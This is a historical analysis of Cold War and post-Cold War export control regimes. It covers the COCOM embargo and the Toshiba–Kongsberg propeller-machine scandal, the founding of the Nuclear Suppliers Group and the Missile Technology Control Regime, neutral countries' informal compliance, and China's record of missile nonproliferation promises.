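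The European suppliers had broken American rules but not COCOM's. The United States had proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the common list after the events in Poland, and the allies had resisted. They accepted that COCOM should slow the growth of Soviet military power, but most did not think its mandate included punishing the Soviet Union for its conduct.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In the Toshiba–Kongsberg case, firms in two member countries clearly broke a rule that every member supported. COCOM banned sales to the Soviet bloc of milling machines that could move a cutting tool along more than two axes at once. Such machines can carve the complex curves of a quiet submarine propeller. The Soviet Union wanted them because it had learned from an American spy ring led by John Walker that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise.

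In 1980 the Soviet trading organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which was half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. The parties signed five contracts in 1981. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines for about $17 million, and the trading house C. Itoh handled the export. A subsidiary of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, provided the computers that guided the machines and the software for designing propellers. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each machine weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four smaller, five-axis machines in 1983.

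Most smugglers routed goods through a third country, but these sellers instead told their governments that the nine-axis machines had two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad. The Japanese trade ministry did not notice that the model on the licence differed from the one that left the factory. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that a ministry official had advised the company on how to avoid the rules. Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to Leningrad six times to install the equipment.

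Japanese and Pentagon officials gave different accounts of how the sale came to light, and both may be true. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager had demanded money in 1985 for his silence and, when nobody paid, had written to COCOM. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. A Detroit newspaper made the story public in April 1987, six years after the first contracts.

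#### Submarine noise

A Pentagon source quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* said the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by 7 to 10 years, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion over the next 15 to 20 years to catch up. Senator Jesse Helms told Congress that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but now only from 10. Other estimates of the cost ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

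The dates do not fit these claims well. Hideo Aoki, a Japanese defence writer, pointed out that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, before the machines arrived. The American naval analyst Norman Polmar thought the machines were very unlikely to have affected the newest attack submarines, which the Soviet Union had launched by mid-1984. Wako Koeki's former Moscow manager, who had interpreted for the engineers, said the machines were not ready for use until that autumn and that two of them went to a shipyard that built only surface ships. He is a doubtful witness, and King's College London reports that two machines were in place by December 1983. An earlier start would still not explain the improvement that began around 1980.

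Polmar attributed much of the progress to other changes, such as quieter pumps and engine mounts that passed less vibration to the hull. Toshiba's own investigators reported that similar French machines were already in the Soviet Union. An American official answered, in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in", but by 1988 US authorities had given conflicting accounts of the order of events. The machines probably did not cause the first improvements, but Polmar expected them to matter later, by letting the Soviet Union make good propellers faster and more cheaply. The largest estimates of damage are based on the assumption that the sale caused nearly all the change.

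#### Penalties and reforms

The punishment in court was light. In March 1988, a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, fined the company 2 million yen (about $15,700), and suspended both prison sentences (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). Prosecutors could charge them only over later shipments of parts and software, because the three-year time limit for charges over the machines themselves had expired. Some employees in Norway also escaped prosecution because the time limit had passed.

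Other penalties cost the companies more. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, a penalty that King's College London values at more than $100 million, and barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to them for three months. The chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation resigned, although investigators found no sign that the parent company had known of the sale. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager with giving false information.

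The U.S. Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba imports for up to five years. The Reagan administration opposed the ban, arguing that allies might leave COCOM if one member punished their firms. American companies that bought Toshiba components also lobbied against it. Wrubel records that Congress included the amendment proposing the ban in its 1988 trade act.

The scandal exposed how few people some members assigned to export controls. Before it broke, Japan had about ten people to review some 200,000 licences a year. Norway had six licensing officials, while the United States had about 620 people in licensing, inspection and enforcement. Afterwards, Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and lengthened the time limit for prosecution to five years, and it planned to increase the number of inspectors to 80. Norway proposed to extend its limit from two years to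 ten, hire more licensing staff and carry out random checks on companies.

### How well the members complied

The case that COCOM worked rests mainly on the 1980s. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the members agreed to allow no exceptions for sales of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union. In January 1982 they held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years. Over the next few years they added machine tools, chipmaking equipment and software to the list, removed simpler computers after a ten-year argument, and appointed military advisers. They did this during the pipeline dispute and a deep recession. The National Academies panel attributed this cooperation to a shared view of the threat, since no ally seriously disputed that Western dual-use technology could strengthen the Soviet armed forces. It judged COCOM "a reasonably effective, albeit imperfect, instrument".

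Critics could point to the Toshiba contracts, which the companies signed and fulfilled during the same revival. Governments had tightened the rules without hiring enough people to apply them. The panel also found that members differed widely in how they checked sales to countries outside COCOM, and called this the weakest link in the system. The consensus rule was part of the trouble, because a single objection could keep an obsolete item on the list, and members who no longer believed in the restriction might then stop enforcing it. The panel wanted to keep requiring unanimous agreement to add items, but not to remove them.

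Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that COCOM worked overall but stress how often members overlooked violations, even though most conditions favoured the regime. They also find that Soviet agencies wasted some of what they acquired. A truck factory, military plants and the state tourist company might all compete for the same IBM computer. These Soviet failings therefore hid some of the effects of COCOM members' poor compliance.

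A better test of compliance is what members would have sold without COCOM. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1979 that they would have restricted military technology anyway, but would probably have relaxed controls on dual-use industrial goods. COCOM therefore made the most difference to dual-use goods, which were also the goods its members argued about most. On the available evidence, governments usually followed the rules in direct sales of goods they agreed were dangerous. They were much less reliable at policing their own firms, and least reliable where they thought the control list was too long.

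### Why COCOM closed

The shared threat that had united the members disappeared quickly. In June 1990, as communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, COCOM's members agreed in Paris to lift many of the restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet Union, the Heritage Foundation noted at the time. After the Soviet Union broke up, they set up a cooperation forum that offered to loosen controls on exports to the successor states and other reforming countries if they built export controls of their own. NonPro Archive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), a summary of a British government paper, shows that Britain favoured small procedural concessions first and would consider taking a country off the list of targets only as that country enforced its controls and made progress on democracy and arms control.

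In April 1993, American and Russian scientists wrote in the National Academies' *Joint Statement of the Delegations of the RAS and NAS* that Russia, COCOM's former target, might eventually come fully within it. Instead, COCOM's members met in The Hague on 16 November 1993 and agreed to end it and set up a new arrangement. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, they no longer thought an East-West focus was the right basis for export controls. They worried more about weapons spreading to unstable regions, and wanted Russia's help in preventing it.

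After COCOM closed the following March, its members kept applying its lists through their national laws while they negotiated a successor that Russia could join.

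## Choosing the founding members: nuclear and missile suppliers

COCOM's founders were allies who excluded their main rival, the Soviet Union. The founders of the nuclear and missile regimes made opposite choices from each other about Soviet membership. The nuclear suppliers included the Soviet Union from their first meeting in 1975, along with France, which had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The seven governments that announced the missile regime in 1987 left out both the Soviet Union and China.

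### The London meetings

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. Its other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Exporters that have signed it may sell nuclear equipment to countries it does not recognise as nuclear powers only under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. By 1974 a group of exporters called the Zangger Committee was listing the equipment this rule covered. The list left out the technology for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing), the two ways to make the explosive for a bomb.

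France did not belong to the committee. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes a March 1974 report in which American officials warned that other exporters might drop the committee's rules if they feared that France would undercut them. India tested a nuclear device two months later. Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced suppliers over a large public conference, probably because it would be easier to manage. He also wanted other powers to share the work, since he was reluctant to have the United States "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote".

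The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. By December 1974 the British, Canadian and Soviet governments had accepted. West Germany would come only if France did, and American officials thought Japan was also unlikely to join without France. French diplomats worried that poorer countries would accuse them of joining a cartel and that the other suppliers would isolate them. In April 1975 Kissinger persuaded the French by promising that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect existing contracts, and that its meetings would be confidential. When French officials predicted that the group would agree only on the least common denominator, the American official George Vest conceded that this was "the nature of such activities".

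The main dispute that year was over full-scope safeguards, which Canada wanted suppliers to require of buyers. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a study based on British archives, reports that British officials thought four of the seven governments supported this rule and two more would accept it if France did. France refused because the rule would in effect impose a treaty that France had rejected. Kissinger would not risk losing France. In November 1975 the seven governments agreed to require inspection only of what they supplied.

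Membership grew to 15 over the next two years, and in February 1978 the IAEA published the guidelines at the members' request. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) sets out the conditions for sales to countries without recognised nuclear weapons:

- The buyer's government must promise not to use the items for any nuclear explosive.
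- The buyer must accept IAEA safeguards on the items and protect them from theft.
- If a supplier sells an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, the safeguards must also cover plants of the same type that the buyer builds within an agreed period.
- The buyer may not use a supplied enrichment plant, or a copy of it, to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent.
- Suppliers should "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

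The last condition was weak. The United States had wanted suppliers to help run any such plant they sold, but the others would only recommend it. A member could also sell a reactor to a country that ran other nuclear plants without inspection. Hibbs (2024) points out in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that the rules allowed such sales to India and Pakistan until 1992.

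### Why the Soviet Union cooperated

The Soviet Union wanted stricter rules, and in January 1978 it wrote to the IAEA that it would keep pressing suppliers to require full-scope safeguards. Its allies Poland and Czechoslovakia announced that they would immediately apply the rule to their own exports. Bidgood, a researcher on nuclear proliferation, finds that at the London meetings the United States sided with the Soviet Union more often than with France, West Germany or Japan.

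The United States and the Soviet Union agreed because neither wanted new nuclear states. Each regretted having helped another country's nuclear programme. China had used Soviet assistance to develop its own weapons, and India had used American heavy water in the reactor that made the plutonium for its test. The Soviet government also particularly feared a West German bomb. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the US research organisation CNA, describes a bargain the superpowers worked out between 1964 and 1966. It left NATO's existing nuclear arrangements in place and denied West Germany independent nuclear weapons, which opened the way to the 1968 treaty. The Soviet Union had therefore accepted the new group's purpose before the London meetings. It was also not yet a major nuclear exporter, so it would lose few sales under strict rules.

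American officials were unsure how the Soviet government would feel about being the only communist member, and thought it would help to promise that the first seven members would be the nucleus of a larger group. The 1976 expansion brought in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, as well as four Western European countries. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated beyond export controls. In August 1977 Soviet officials told the United States that South Africa had prepared a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from both governments helped prevent the test, although South Africa later built nuclear weapons. American and Soviet officials kept meeting about proliferation after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, while COCOM was tightening its embargo on the Soviet Union.

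Including a rival made some subjects harder to discuss. The United States hesitated to invite Brazil, partly because it did not want to expose its talks with Brazil to the Soviet Union. In 1978 British officials avoided raising Pakistan's purchases through the group, partly because they feared the Soviet Union would exploit the matter to draw Pakistan closer to Moscow.

### The group stops meeting, 1978–1991

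The full group met in September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991. After Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, his officials reversed Kissinger's approach and pressed for full-scope safeguards. France and West Germany still objected, and France talked of leaving. The Carter administration then turned to a separate international study of reprocessing and other parts of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that this had sidelined the safeguards question.

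French officials argued that another meeting would revive developing countries' suspicions that the suppliers were ganging up on them. But France also told Britain that it would not block a meeting if the others wanted one, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union all did. The consensus rule explains why the members could not agree on full-scope safeguards, but ending talks on everything else was partly an American choice.

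The members had not yet dealt with dual-use goods, and Pakistan was buying them. By 1976 British officials knew that it might be seeking inverters for uranium enrichment. The group was no longer meeting, so Britain restricted its own exports in 1978 and approached other governments one by one. It started with the five countries it knew made suitable inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) and went on to six that might. Stewart finds that the resulting controls were slow and differed from country to country. He thinks the group could have coordinated them if it had kept meeting, even without agreement on full-scope safeguards.

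Iraq's secret nuclear programme, exposed around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, persuaded governments to revive the group. The Netherlands hosted the first meeting in The Hague. France had by then signalled that it would accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1992. Stewart links France's change of policy to Iraq and to the end of the Cold War, which made the independent line inherited from Charles de Gaulle harder to justify.

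In April 1992, 27 governments meeting in Warsaw made full-scope safeguards a condition for exporting trigger-list items to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) allows an exception when an existing plant needs an item to operate safely, as long as that plant is under safeguards. The full-scope requirement does not apply to contracts already signed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) announced that its members had also agreed to control about 65 dual-use items.

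By then most members, including the United States and Germany, had adopted some form of the safeguards rule on their own. British officials still valued the common version because national practice had been patchy. The exceptions soon caused disputes. In 1994 members questioned whether Russia was keeping its promise when it supplied India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant.

### The missile regime of 1987

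No treaty restricted missiles when the United States began to worry about them. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists the events that caused this concern. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India launched a space rocket in 1980, and a German company tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. Two of these cases involved European suppliers, so the United States had to start with its own allies. Britain, France, Italy, West Germany and the United States began talks in 1983, and Canada and Japan joined later. The seven reached an interim agreement in 1985.

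The regime's founders wanted to keep more countries from obtaining missiles that could deliver a nuclear bomb. The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987) limits the original guidelines to nuclear delivery systems and exempts manned aircraft. The strictest controls start at a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres. Richard Speier, an American negotiator quoted by Spector, explained that a relatively crude nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms, and that 300 kilometres was the strategic distance in the smallest regions where the founders thought a country might use one. The rules apply to space rockets as well as weapons. For less sensitive items, such as propellants and ground equipment, members promised only to review each sale.

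The founders had reasons to keep the group small. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who also handled COCOM, insisted that every member have strict, enforceable trade controls. All seven governments belonged to COCOM, whose main target was still the Soviet Union, so discussing missile parts in detail with Soviet officials would have been awkward.

The narrow membership allowed stricter rules than the nuclear suppliers had managed. The nuclear guidelines of 1978 only urged restraint in selling enrichment plants, whereas the missile guidelines banned the export of factories for the most restricted missiles. But it also left two major producers, the Soviet Union and China, without any commitments. From 1988 the Soviet Union supplied the Afghan government with Scuds, which fall into the most restricted category. That year China sold Saudi Arabia some tens of missiles with a range of about 3,000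 kilometres. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, China is the only country to have transferred missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, apart from American sales to Britain. FAS's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Chronology* records that the United States imposed sanctions on China in May 1991 for selling Pakistan components and technology for the Chinese M-11 missile. Chinese firms kept supplying missile technology to several countries even after China began promising in 1992 to stop.

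Despite these sales, the members tightened their own rules. Inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for its missiles, and such warheads can weigh much less than a nuclear bomb. In 1992–93 the members extended the guidelines to all weapons of mass destruction. They agreed to presume denial for any missile, whatever its size, that a buyer seemed to want for delivering such weapons, and to require a licence for any missile that could fly 300 kilometres.

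### Does a small start lead to deeper commitments?

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) gives a general argument for the approach the missile suppliers took. Many international organisations start with few members and expand. The paper proposes that governments might choose this because a group that starts with the states most willing to cooperate, and admits others later, can reach deeper commitments than one that includes everybody at once. A commitment is deep if it makes states do much that they would not have done anyway.

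Suppose seven suppliers set export rules by consensus, and each will accept rules only up to a certain strictness. On a scale from 0 to 10, their limits, invented for this example, are 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 3. If all seven found the group, the strictest rule they can agree on is 3. If only the four strictest found it, they can agree on 8. The two states with a limit of 7 will join later if membership brings them benefits, such as shared intelligence, worth at least one point. Once inside, they cannot loosen the rule, because the founders can block any change. The group ends up with six members and a strictness of 8, instead of seven members and a strictness of 3.

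The missile regime developed much as this argument predicts. In a State Department statement, *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Marks 10th Anniversary*, Burns (1997) counts 21 countries that joined in the first ten years. They had to accept rules the founders had written, and the United States sometimes demanded more. Spector reports that the United States would support several applicants only if they gave up missiles in the most restricted category, and that South Africa also had to end its space-rocket programme. The founders could not have made such demands of countries that were already members.

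The nuclear group's first years also fit, since France had the lowest limit and the rules went no further than France would accept. But the example assumes that each state's limit stays the same whoever else joins, which was not true in 1975, when West Germany would not attend without France. A group without either of them could have agreed on full-scope safeguards, but the agreement would not have covered the reprocessing plant France had contracted to sell Pakistan or the sensitive nuclear technology West Germany was selling to Brazil. The remaining suppliers might also have backed away from a strict rule, as American officials had warned in 1974. Willing states may accept such a rule only if their competitors are bound by one too.

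The 1992 rule is harder for the theory to explain, because a group that had started broad adopted a deep commitment without expelling anyone. France had become willing to accept a stricter rule for reasons that had little to do with the group. A supporter of the theory could answer that adopting the rule took 17 years, during which Pakistan built its enrichment programme. But a smaller group might not have done better, since many of Pakistan's purchases were dual-use goods that the safeguards rule did not cover.

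Both regimes tightened their rules in 1992–93 after governments learned about Iraq's weapons programmes, so that discovery probably explains part of the missile regime's deepening as well. The effect of a small start cannot be isolated by comparing two cases that also differ in technology, period and legal background. The small-start argument was itself offered as one explanation among many for why organisations start small.

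The theory is also about what members promise, and a strict promise may still deny a target very little. In the earlier formula, strict members achieve little if outsiders replace most of the lost sales. The missile founders were better placed than this suggests, because countries building their own missiles often needed Western firms' parts and expertise, which the seven governments could control. These governments had much less influence over a buyer who wanted a complete Scud. If the nuclear suppliers had left out France, a seller of whole reprocessing plants would have been free to set its own terms.

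Planners who want to start with the most willing states also have to identify them correctly, and alliances were a poor guide to willingness in 1975. The Soviet Union favoured stricter nuclear rules than France or West Germany, even though it was COCOM's main target. A group limited to American allies would have excluded one of the strictest suppliers and included the two that objected most to full-scope safeguards.

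## Getting cooperation from suppliers who stay outside

Members of a regime can ask a supplier to follow some of the rules even if it refuses to join or they refuse to admit it. COCOM's members did this with Europe's neutral countries, and the United States tried for more than a decade to do it with China over missiles. The missile regime also formally recognises a few outside states as adherents. The results varied widely. One Swedish company was stricter than its competitors in COCOM countries, whereas China delivered missiles to Pakistan within a year of making a written promise that the United States understood to forbid such deliveries.

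### Sweden and Switzerland in 1951

Sweden and Switzerland were free to join COCOM when it began, but both thought membership incompatible with neutrality. *No room for neutrality* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) uses American, British, Swedish, Finnish and COCOM archives to show how the United States still got much of what it wanted from both countries. They could make many of the goods that COCOM members had stopped selling to the East, and Czechoslovak officials were already trying to buy such goods through them. American officials also feared for COCOM itself, because its European members did not want to restrict items that communist countries could buy from a neutral neighbour.

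In October 1950 the Swedish government agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. It added that it sold Swedish-made war materials only to traditional customers, none of them behind the Iron Curtain. The United States also wanted limits on other Swedish goods, so it restricted and delayed sales of strategic materials to Sweden. In June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, then a senior Swedish official and later secretary-general of the United Nations, reached an unofficial understanding with the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth. Sweden gave general assurances that it would not re-export American strategic goods to the East and would, if possible, avoid selling its own there.

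"If possible" was a loose promise, but Swedish companies received specific instructions. They had to refuse communist orders for anything on COCOM's lists unless the government approved the sale, and tell the customer that they lacked the capacity or the raw materials. The ball-bearing maker SKF, which the United States had pressed directly, restricted its sales more than its competitors in COCOM countries did. Polish buyers concluded that the Swedes were "more Catholic than the Pope" after buying from NATO countries the bearings they could not get from Sweden.

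The Swiss first offered to hold their strategic exports to Eastern Europe at the "normal" level of 1949–50, so that they would not profit from COCOM's embargo. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss orders for American goods. *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State* (Patterson, 1951), a secret telegram from July 1951, reports what the American negotiator, Linder, found in the Swiss figures. The Swiss proposed annual quotas worth $5 million for 24 of 102 listed items and no exports of the rest. They also wanted to fulfil existing contracts, worth about $6 million in 1951 alone. Exports that year could therefore have reached nearly twice the "normal" level, which was already well above the 1947–48 average of about $3 million. Some of the quotas covered goods that Switzerland did not even produce, such as nickel and diamonds.

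Linder said the American aim was "no quota", and the Swiss replied that an embargo was impossible for a neutral. He then told them he could not recommend that the US government license the exports they were waiting for. Patterson reported the next day that the whole American delegation thought this had shaken the Swiss. Later that month the two sides made an oral gentlemen's agreement, known as Hotz–Linder, under which Switzerland cut exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level. Its limits were slightly looser than COCOM's, and the United States accepted them.

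Neither government could have promised this in public. The Swiss had warned in 1949 that if their talks with the United States became known, they would have to flatly deny that they intended to cooperate. Because nothing was published, both countries could keep describing their controls as their own policy. The historian Birgit Karlsson, whom Jensen-Eriksen quotes, observed that the United States cared more about the content of the policy than its form, while Sweden cared more about the form. The United States could therefore give way on form and Sweden on content.

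This arrangement put the neutrals at a disadvantage. As non-members, they had to keep proving that they could be trusted, and each had to deal with the United States alone. Denmark belonged to COCOM and could join other small members in blocking American proposals, so in practice it kept a more independent trade policy than Sweden did.

American pressure does not fully explain the neutrals' cooperation. A British official suspected that the Swiss were also "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". The effect on trade is hard to measure. The neutrals supplied about half of all non-communist exports to communist Europe during the Korean War, and close to 40 per cent at the end of the 1950s. These figures cover all kinds of goods, and the share was high partly because COCOM countries were selling so little. Swiss firms only partly filled their "essential" quotas in 1952, but their trade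 with the Soviet Union had been falling since 1949 anyway. The Swiss government ended the agreement in September 1954, after COCOM shortened its lists, but went on restricting strategic exports. Sweden controlled re-exports imperfectly, and around 1960 American officials complained that goods sent there were going on to the Soviet bloc.

### The re-export agreements of the 1980s

In the 1980s the United States went back to the neutrals with a longer list of requests. According to the National Academies panel, it wanted outside countries to prevent unauthorised re-exports, monitor how Soviet-bloc buyers used permitted goods, control their own equivalent products, and help with enforcement. In return it could offer easier licensing, because American law treated a country with controls equivalent to COCOM's like a member. No country accepted the whole list. Most of the agreements did not cover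 goods the countries made themselves, as noted above in the discussion of foreign availability.

The CIA's declassified study *Switzerland* (1987) describes how the country cooperated with COCOM from outside. A Swiss firm that wanted a controlled American machine asked its government for an import certificate, known as a Swiss Blue. In it, the government certified that the machine was for use in Switzerland and could go to the Soviet bloc only with a Swiss licence and the consent of the country that had supplied it. From January 1986 the Swiss also required proof that controlled goods passing through the country had a lawful destination. They copied their control list from COCOM's and updated it when COCOM did, but their regulations never mentioned COCOM.

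The protection depended on the exporting country asking for a certificate, and France, Britain and Italy did not do so consistently. Without one, the Swiss could allow the goods to go east. Swiss law also did not regulate trade by Swiss-registered firms in controlled goods that never entered the country. Foreign officials could not inspect Swiss companies, although Swiss officials would make checks for them. The CIA found few prosecutions, and it suspected that customs officers had accidentally discovered the only known attempt to evade the new transit rule.

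Swiss-made goods were the larger gap. Firms could sell high technology to the Soviet bloc up to an annual limit set by value, so an advanced machine counted the same as a simple one of equal price. A product qualified as Swiss if controlled foreign components made up no more than 10 to 15 per cent of its value, however sensitive they were. The Swiss refused to consult American officials about particular sales because they thought this would amount to joining COCOM. The CIA traced these limits to the 1951 agreement, so the practice seems to have outlived the agreement's formal end in 1954.

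Sweden's rule of the same period, reproduced in *Sweden* (1986), was an "Ordinance on the Reexport of High Technology". Finland had drawn a similar line in the 1950s, when it helped to stop Western goods going on to the Soviet Union but refused to stop selling the Soviets its own ships and copper. Neutral governments were probably more willing to control re-exports than their own products for two reasons. They could present a re-export rule as respect for the terms on which they had bought the goods, whereas restricting their own products looked like taking part in the embargo. The supplier could also threaten to stop selling the item itself, while to limit Swiss machine tools the United States had to threaten Swiss access to something else.

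### China's first promise on missiles

China was harder to influence than the neutrals. It was a nuclear power and both a target of the missile regime and a supplier outside it. But its space industry wanted to launch American satellites, and from 1988 the United States licensed them for launch on Chinese rockets. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sold the launches, also traded in missile technology. Kan (2005), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report to the US Congress, describes how the United States used these licences as a reward and a penalty.

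The first round concerned the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. In 1991 the United States sanctioned Great Wall and another Chinese state company over sales of M-11 technology to Pakistan. The sanctions affected exports of satellites and supercomputers. In March 1992 China promised in writing to abide by the regime's original "guidelines and parameters", and the United States lifted the sanctions. American officials said publicly that the promise covered the M-11.

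Gordon Oehler, who had headed the CIA's centre on weapons proliferation, later testified that China delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan that November. China answered American complaints by arguing that the regime's rules did not apply to the M-11. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime* explains that the missile's advertised range with a 500-kilogram payload was 280 kilometres, just short of the regime's 300-kilometre threshold. American experts replied that the missile could easily fly another 20 kilometres if its users shifted or slightly reduced the payload.

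In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions again, but only for missile components. A finding that China had sent complete missiles would have required much heavier penalties, and officials argued about the evidence for seven years. According to one press report, they held back because the missiles were still in their crates at a Pakistani air base. In September 1999 US intelligence agencies publicly confirmed that Pakistan had M-11 missiles from China, but the State Department said it needed a higher standard of evidence. A Senate committee accused the Clinton administration of deliberately delaying the decision. In November 2000 the administration determined that Chinese entities had transferred items in the most restricted category, and waived the sanctions at the same time.

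### The promises of 1994 and 2000

In October 1994 China made a narrower, more clearly worded promise not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. This settled the argument about the M-11, because the test was now what a missile could do, not what the seller advertised. The United States lifted the 1993 sanctions the next month. In January 1995 the two governments agreed that China could launch 15 American-built satellites into high orbit by the end of 2001.

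China kept the part of this promise that was easiest to check. Rasmussen's *Chinese Missile Technology Control* (2007) finds that it stopped transferring complete ballistic missile systems by the mid-1990s, and that in 1997 it refused to sell Saudi Arabia replacements for the missiles it had supplied in 1988. Trade in parts and know-how continued. The CIA reportedly found that between mid-1994 and mid-1995 China had sent Iran computerised machine tools and dozens, perhaps hundreds, of missile guidance systems. In 1996 US intelligence reportedly concluded that China had given Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a missile factory, though analysts disagreed about whether the plant would make whole M-11s or only major components.

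China declared in October 1996 that its promises had never covered the regime's list of parts and technology. The 1994 text could be read that way, since it mentioned only missiles. The factory is harder to defend on those grounds, because the original guidelines, which China had accepted in 1992, banned such exports.

After three failed Chinese launches destroyed satellites made by the American companies Hughes and Loral, the companies gave China rocket design information without the required licences. A congressional committee concluded in 1999 that this had probably helped China's ballistic missile programme. A leaked White House memo of March 1998 had nevertheless proposed a larger bargain, in which China would adopt effective missile export controls in return for more launches, a blanket waiver of sanctions on them, and American support for its membership of the regime. At the summit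 that June, China would say only that it was "actively studying" membership.

The United States stopped processing satellite licences in February 2000. That November China promised not to help "in any way, any country" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It also promised to publish export controls. The United States waived the sanctions, agreed to resume processing licences, and offered to discuss extending the launch agreement. China's promise was much broader than its 1994 promise, but it still omitted the regime's less restricted missiles and set no date for the new controls.

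In the first months of 2001 a Chinese company reportedly made 12 shipments of components to Pakistan's missile programmes. The United States sanctioned the firm in September, and because of how American law defined the offender, the sanctions blocked satellite exports to all of China for two years. Part of the dispute was again over what China's promise covered. Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, said in February 2002 that China should stop exempting contracts it had signed before November 2000.

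### The export law of 2002

China published its missile regulations and a control list in August 2002, just before a senior American official arrived to prepare a summit. The Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* describes the list as virtually identical to the regime's. The regulations also barred exporters from selling unlisted goods that they knew, or should have known, would go to a weapons programme. Kan points out that China did not adopt the regime's strong presumption of denial for the most restricted missiles.

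Exports continued after the law took effect. In May 2003 the United States banned imports from NORINCO, a large state arms company, for sending missile technology to Iran. American investigators also reported that between 2002 and the 2003 invasion Iraq imported rocket guidance software from China that was disguised as children's software.

Weak enforcement explains some of this. The Arms Control Association found that Chinese officials still relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal deals, and that the customs post at Dandong, on the North Korean border, lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles. When China announced penalties for the first time, against two chemical companies in 2004, it did not describe what they had done.

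The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) finds that Chinese sales had contributed to missile programmes, contrary to China's promise of November 2000. It describes a cycle from 1992 to 2000 in which American intelligence detected a sale, China denied it or said the sale broke no promise, and long talks ended with a new promise and a waiver of sanctions. Much of the evidence for particular sales came from American intelligence, often through leaks to newspapers, and China denied most of it.

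It is also unclear how much the Chinese government knew. George Tenet, then CIA director, told senators in 2002 that firms sometimes acted on their own and that the government condoned some of their activities. The investigators in Iraq found no evidence of official complicity there and thought newly privatised state companies had been willing to evade the controls.

### China's application

China's foreign minister wrote to the regime's chair in September 2003 that his country was ready to consider membership. Officials from both sides met in Paris in February 2004 to compare control lists, and in Beijing in June to discuss enforcement. The Arms Control Association dates the application to July 2004, but Zaborsky, writing that autumn, thought China had not yet applied officially.

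Zaborsky favoured admitting China. He argued that the regime should concentrate on active exporters, because other applicants such as Malta and Cyprus exported no missile technology, while China, outside the regime, was under no international constraint. Most of the Chinese companies under American sanctions did no business with American firms, so the sanctions had little effect on them. Joint space projects would give them something to lose and let the United States see more of China's programme. Others in Washington thought that China would cooperate more readily if it had helped to write the rules.

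Opponents replied that membership would exempt China from some American sanctions, give it shared intelligence, and loosen controls on missile technology going to China. Under the consensus rule, China could also block stricter controls. China's record of reading its commitments narrowly supported their case, and press reports in 2004 alleged that Chinese firms were supplying Iran during the membership talks.

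When the members met in Seoul in October 2004, a few weeks after the United States had imposed sanctions on eight more Chinese companies, they could not agree to invite China. *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (Arms Control Today, 2004) quotes a US official as saying, "They're not there yet." The members also put off ten other applicants. China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group that May, so a poor reputation did not keep it out of every regime. The members did not take up the question at their 2005 meeting in Madrid. Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge progress, but all the members thought China had to do much more to stop sensitive exports.

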